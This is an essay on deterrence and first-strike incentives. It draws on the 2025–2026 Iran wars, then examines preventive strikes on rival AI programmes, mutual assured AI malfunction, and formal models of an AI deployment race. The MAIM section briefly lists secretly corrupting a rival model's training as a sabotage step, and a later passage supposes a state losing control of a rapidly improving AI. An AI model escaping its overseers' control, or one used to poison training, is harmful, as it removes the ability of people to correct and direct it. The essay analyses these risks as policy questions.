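Israel had good reason to expect retaliation, because Iran had fired drones and missiles at it twice in 2024, once in response to the bombing of an Iranian embassy building in Damascus. Israel also prepared for it, reportedly by building a secret drone base inside Iran, which it used to hit missile launchers near Tehran at the start of the attack. Israel killed more than 30 senior commanders, many of them on the first day. Iran first responded about six hours later by launching more than 100 drones, according to ISW's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025).

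Over 12 days, Iran launched about 550 missiles and 1,000 drones. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that about 50 of the missiles struck Israel and that five killed 20 civilians. Iran had trouble coordinating large salvos because Israel kept attacking Iranian forces. Israel claimed to have destroyed 50 to 60 per cent of an estimated 200 to 250 launchers, but The Insider says that images confirm the destruction of only 60 launchers and one estimate puts the number at 20.

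Iran was almost certain to retaliate, but this did not deter Israel from striking. The simplest explanation is that Israel thought an Iranian nuclear weapon would be far worse than anything Iran's missiles could do, so it expected to gain more from a strike than it would lose to retaliation. Striking first also reduced the damage Iran could do in response.

The war probably made a second attack more likely by showing how much damage Iran's retaliation did. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran had deliberately held back in 2025 while it studied how American and Israeli defences worked, and that outsiders mistook this for weakness. Such a strategy is easy to read into events afterwards, and Israeli strikes on launchers explain some of the restraint. But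 whether or not Iran held back deliberately, its retaliation in 2025 made it look less able to retaliate than it was.

The second war resembled the example of the drone containers. Within a week, the attackers claimed to have destroyed 75 per cent of Iran's launchers, and by the second week they had cut its missile fire by 90 per cent. Yet Armstrong (2026) points out that Iran kept damaging refineries and blocking tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. By then it had launched at least 5,400 missiles and drones, less than a tenth of them at Israel. Many of the rest hit Gulf states, where each one could do more economic damage.

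Iran's drones also imposed a high cost on the defence. Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* puts the price of the most common type at about $35,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor at $3.4 million. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days, at a cost of about $5.8 billion, which would have bought Iran about 165,000 drones. Some of those Patriots were fired at ballistic missiles, for which there was no cheap alternative, but interceptor drones costing as little as $1,000 could have replaced many of the rest. Defence against drones may therefore become much cheaper than it was in 2026.

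The attackers seem to have misjudged the damage from retaliation more than its likelihood. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) reports that, according to two officials familiar with the planning, the American government had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Asked about the failure to foresee the closure, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said, "It took a while for them to understand how big that risk is." An attacker already knows what a nuclear warhead would do to a city, but may learn what a conventional force can do only after the war has started, when it is too late for deterrence.

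Fighting continued after the ceasefire of 8 April. In July, Iran was still firing missiles and drones at countries that hosted American bases. In early December, the United States was blockading Iranian shipping, and Iran claimed that more tankers had hit mines in the strait, as CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported. President Trump boasted that the blockade was working "without even using major force". The United States may have preferred a blockade to more bombing partly because of the damage from Iran's earlier retaliation, though Trump presented the blockade as a sign of strength.

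### Do faster machines reward striking first?

Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* examines how the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over choices in battle could upset deterrence. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises the speed argument as saying that a force fighting at machine speed might win sooner but might also lose sooner. A government that fears losing a war quickly has a reason to start it.

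The size of that incentive depends on how much an attacker can destroy before the victim responds:

share of force lost before responding = share destroyed per minute × minutes to respond

If an attacker destroys 2 per cent of the victim's force each minute and the victim takes five minutes to respond, the victim loses 10 per cent. If AI raises the rate to 10 per cent a minute, the victim loses half. Both sides can calculate this in advance, so each has more reason to fear the other, and Schelling's spiral of ever lower standards of evidence could begin. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* reaches a similar conclusion about air bases, where survival now depends on seeing a raid before it launches or launching one's own.

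The first reply to Horowitz follows from the same formula. If the victim's defences also run on AI and respond in 30 seconds, the victim loses only 5 per cent, less than before either side had AI, so the incentive to attack falls. However, a 30-second response leaves people almost no time to recognise a false alarm, which raises the risk of an accidental battle.

A better reply is that autonomy can remove the need to respond quickly. If hidden drones can still carry out their orders a week after an attack, even with the leaders dead and communications cut, the government gains nothing by rushing. Submarines give nuclear powers the same freedom to wait. Horowitz accepts part of this in his 2026 article, noting that uncrewed vessels able to stay at sea for months could make a small country's second strike more reliable. He adds that nuclear states already plan for the possibility of losing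 a conventional war, so even a very fast defeat would not necessarily undermine their nuclear deterrent.

Whether speed gives an advantage to the side that strikes first therefore depends on how a country builds its force. If its drones were kept on a few airfields and relied on one control centre, both sides would have a reason to attack first. Scattering the drones in containers would remove that reason, provided that most of them would survive an attack and the attacker believed the survivors could do enough damage.

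Iran's wars partly support both sides of the argument. Striking first clearly helped the attackers. In 2026, Iran's launches fell rapidly after the first four days, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. But striking first did not decide the war, because the weapons Iran had hidden could keep doing damage for months.

The speed of a war also has physical limits. A drone that flies at 200 km/h needs five hours to cover 1,000 km, however quickly its software makes decisions. The danger from speed is greatest with weapons already in place, such as malware in a command network or drones in a shed outside an airfield. A government that suspects they are there can search for them, post guards and move its aircraft, none of which requires it to strike first.

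## Would a state strike a rival's AI programme?

A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's future AI could attack the data centres, laboratories or chip factories the rival needs to build it. The best time for such a preventive strike would be early, while the attacker's own missiles and submarines still force the rival to be careful about how it retaliates. The attacker would lose that protection once the rival's AI could find those weapons or block orders from reaching them.

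Suppose that, on the scale used so far, the state counts domination by the rival as a loss of 500, half the loss from a nuclear attack. It sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival's AI will lead to domination, and a 50 per cent chance that a strike on the AI programme would prevent it. The strike would then reduce the state's expected loss by 0.2 × 0.5 × 500, or 50. Since nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000, the strike is worthwhile as long as the chance of it causing a nuclear war is below 5 per cent. If the state sees only a 2 per cent chance of domination, that limit falls to 0.5 per cent.

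Whether a state would strike a rival's AI programme depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (an earlier version was titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), sets out the conditions that create pressure for such an attack. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most mental work. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study found the danger greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid changes and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop and adopt it.

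*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. But a government could still attack if it mistakenly believed its weapons were at risk. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a war already under way.

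### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this motive into a deterrent. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

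A rival might begin its sabotage by secretly corrupting the training of an AI model, then escalate to open cyber attacks, and then to bombing data centres. If that failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The main idea MAIM borrows from nuclear deterrence is that both sides are safer if both stay vulnerable. States would avoid hardening their AI projects against attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome of an AI race, but notes that this would be stable only if each side could observe and sabotage the other's projects.

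MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it threatens to stop a state from developing a technology at all, while nuclear deterrence lets a state keep its weapons but threatens to punish it for using them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM can therefore work without weapons that survive a first strike, and even if the victim doesn't know who sabotaged it.

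This answers part of Wildeford and Delaney's critique in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. Some of the seven, such as knowing whom to retaliate against, matter less if the aim is to disable a project. But the comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

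The punishment under MAIM is also much weaker than nuclear retaliation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If a project costs 10 and success is worth 500, even a 5 per cent chance of evading sabotage makes the attempt worthwhile. By comparison, a government that fails in a nuclear first strike could lose 1,000.

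Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but in making it they concede that the threat might not deter.

### Knowing when to strike

AI improves gradually, without any event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help.

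The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is the last possible moment to act. AI speeds up research a little more with each new model, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. An AI company also can't reliably predict what its next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would know even less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also sees no obvious threshold for attack.

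Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. The analogy is imperfect, because anyone who blacks out a country knows the act is hostile, while a company training a better programming model may not know that a foreign government sees its work as a threat.

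The attacker also has to know how far the project has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss an advance in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which it had built with far less computing infrastructure than leading American models needed.

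Suppose one of a rival's ten large AI projects is an attempt to build superintelligence. An intelligence agency recognises such an attempt 80 per cent of the time, but also mistakes 20 per cent of ordinary projects for one. On average, it will flag 0.8 superintelligence projects and 1.8 ordinary ones, so only about 31 per cent of its warnings will be right. A government that attacked on every warning would usually hit an ordinary project.

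A state that expects to be attacked by mistake has a reason to attack first. Arnold describes the same kind of spiral that Schelling found between two governments with unreliable warning systems. Hendrycks and Khoja think that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this argument circular, because without inspections a state can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line, which makes its threat of sabotage weak.

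MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But this line would also prohibit a lot of harmless AI development, so states would have more reason to reject it.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy targets. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

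Critics mostly accept this but doubt that attacks would stop a project for good. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to a version saved before the sabotage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better algorithms and ways of training a model across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

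If sabotage only delays a project, the attacker has to keep repeating it. Suppose each attack sets the rival back six months and carries a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. Holding the rival back for five years would take ten attacks, with a total risk of about 18 per cent. In the example at the start of this section, attacking was worthwhile only if the total risk was below 5 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to replace sabotage with inspections after some years, but by then the attacker might already have taken most of that risk.

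Each attack could also become riskier. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI companies become good at keeping out hackers and spies, the only way left to stop them would be to fire missiles at their data centres.

A rival's nuclear weapons are a strong reason not to strike its AI programme. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons, and that a missile strike on an American data centre would probably be worse. They suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

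However, an American president would also have reason to hesitate before starting a nuclear war over a data centre, because China could retaliate. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine destroyed some of its bombers. The target's arsenal is therefore probably better at deterring a large missile attack than at deterring covert sabotage, which may be hard to trace. A state that thought its survival depended on its AI might still respond more violently than Russia did.

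Stealing a rival's AI model could be safer than attacking its AI programme. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, because a trained model is a set of files. With a copy, China might stay close enough to the United States in AI that it would not need to bomb the American programme. A state without the chips or engineers to use a stolen model would benefit less. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

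### The "Suicide Region" model

Tan's December 2025 model covers a different decision, whether to deploy a dangerous AI before a rival does. Tan concludes that the fear restraining nuclear powers would not restrain states in this race.

Tan begins with a nuclear standoff. The rule is the earlier one for calm times, with an added cost, I, for mounting the strike. Striking pays only if the prize is greater than:

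(I + rD) / (1 − r)

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 for an attack to be worthwhile when r is 10 per cent, and 1,020 when r is 50 per cent. Greater damage from retaliation raises this threshold.

In the AI race, two states compete for a prize V, and the first to deploy pays a cost I. There is a chance π that the AI is safe, in which case the leader gets most of the prize and the follower gets a share S. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same ruinous loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

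leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state's expected loss from an unsafe AI is the same whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, D is 1,000, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. A state will deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays the same.

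Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race if it merely convinced leaders that a larger one was possible. Such a disaster might even speed up the race, because a state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. If that state thinks its AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's 79 per cent, the threshold in this example falls from 12.5 to zero.

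The danger cancels out because Tan assumes that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI, so holding back doesn't make anyone safer. If the rival might also hold back, the danger affects the decision again. The table shows how large the prize must be to make deploying worthwhile in the same example.

| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | Prize needed |
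| --- | --- |
| 100% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 |
| 0% | 262.5 |

The same thing happens in the formula for a nuclear first strike. A government that is certain its opponent will attack, and that would suffer as much from the attack as from retaliation, gains by striking first unless retaliation is almost certain. Tan's nuclear standoff looks more stable largely because the model assumes a state that waits will be safe.

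Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way. An earlier RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, considers states that have not yet decided whether to race. It finds that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China, in which accumulating shared risks can also create conditions for cooperation.

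### How much depends on complete domination

Tan assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, leaving it almost nothing. Relaxing this assumption slightly makes little difference. If the loser got a quarter of the prize, the threshold for deploying would rise only from 12.5 to 25. The suicide region would disappear only if the loser's share reached about 49 per cent.

Complete domination matters more because it rules out retaliation. If the loser's nuclear forces still worked, and deploying first carried a 5 per cent chance of an attack that caused the leader a loss of 1,000, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 75. This assumes that only the leader suffers, since equal damage to both sides would cancel out as before.

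*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that the winner would dominate. A state might need to be many generations ahead in AI. It would also have to build the drones or other weapons its AI had designed, and stop its rival from stealing the AI in the meantime. If AI improved so fast that one state gained an enormous lead, that state might lose control of its AI. Domination is still possible, but a conclusion that depends on it is much less certain than the algebra makes it seem.

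In Tan's model, states can't attack each other's AI projects. If they could, a state that distrusted its rival's AI would have a reason to sabotage it as well as to race. Sabotage would also mainly penalise the state about to deploy, and that kind of penalty doesn't cancel out in the model. The model therefore gives MAIM some support, as long as sabotage works and doesn't lead to a war that ruins both sides.

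### Guarantees to a fearful rival

A leading state could reduce the motive for attack by giving its rivals a credible guarantee. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how someone had used them, or block prohibited uses. With such chips, states could offer two kinds of guarantee:

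- **Balance-of-power guarantees** would stop any state from getting too far ahead. States might limit the computing power used to train a model, share access to their best models or give each other a veto over new ones.
- **Sovereignty guarantees** would let the leader stay ahead if it promised not to threaten other states, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

Like a lock on nuclear weapons, a guarantee could help even if the rival only partly trusted it. In the example at the start of this section, the state saw a 20 per cent chance of domination and would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent it. If a guarantee reduced the perceived chance of domination to 4 per cent, the state would accept a risk of nuclear war of only up to 1 per cent.

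Sovereignty guarantees address the fear of disarmament most directly, but states would struggle to verify them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972, and each side could watch for the other's large radars and interceptor sites. Software that finds submarines in existing sonar data would have no such visible equipment. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. They suggest this might be possible if AI running on monitored chips did most of the research, but still very intrusive.

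The leading and lagging states would also want different guarantees. The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because that would let it keep most of the benefits of its AI. The lagging state would worry that by the time someone invented a new way to disarm it, it would be too weak to enforce that guarantee, so it has reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while its threats are still credible. Fearon described this problem, in which a rising state can't commit in advance to restraint once it is stronger.

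Tan finds a related weakness in inspections. Inspections reassure both sides as long as neither is close to deploying AGI, because each can see that it has time for safety work. But if they show that the leader is about to succeed, its rival may rush to deploy an unsafe AI or, if it can, attack. Tan would therefore combine inspections with an agreement to share the benefits. In the example above, however, the loser would need almost half the prize, and a state confident of winning is unlikely to offer that much.

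The leading state may prefer to offer nothing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could instead harden and hide its AI projects and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. This would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which is what China would fear.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States focus on surviving whatever happens in the AI race, rather than trying to win it or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Mazarr also proposes resilience, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience makes a state less dependent on its rival keeping its promises.

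Resilience conflicts with MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable and think rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. A lagging nuclear power could avoid much of this conflict by protecting its retaliatory forces instead of its data centres. Having more submarines at sea and more independent ways to communicate with them would make the state harder to disarm, while leaving its AI projects as exposed as before. It would then have less to fear from a rival's lead in AI, and less reason to attack while it still could.
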